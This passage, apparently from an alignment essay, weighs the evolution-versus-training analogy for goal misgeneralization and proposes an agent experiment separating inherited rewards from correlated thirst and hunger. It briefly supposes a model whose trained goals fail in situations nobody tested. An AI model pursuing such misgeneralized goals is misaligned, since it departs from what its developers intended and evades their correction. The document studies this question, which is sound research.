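This is zero only when h is 1 and a is 0, and gradient descent reaches that point from all three starts. One new example changes the goal within a single lifetime. Evolution has no mechanism for detecting that a living animal has learned the wrong thing and giving it a corrective experience. Developers can also look for such errors in an AI system before release and repeat the training when they find one.

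That reply depends on developers finding the cases that matter and knowing the correct rating for each. Under the second mapping, Hubinger and Soares can keep their conclusion while accepting what Byrnes says about genomes and training. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and an urge to explore, which were useful in their ancestors' world. People then learned to make soft drinks and video games. Developers likewise choose rewards and data before they know every situation a model will meet, and the model may later help create situations that nobody tested.

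Singh and colleagues' world with food and water would allow a more direct test of the dispute. One group of agents could learn from a reward chosen by selection, as in the original experiment. Another could go through ordinary training on fitness itself, keeping its weights from one lifetime to the next, until it ate as much as the first group. The researchers would then remove the rule that thirsty agents cannot eat and stop all further learning. If only the first group kept making needless trips to the water, that would support Byrnes, Turner and Pope, because the inherited reward would be the likely cause. If both groups did, the more likely cause would be that thirst and hunger had always gone together in their experience, a problem that AI training shares with evolution.
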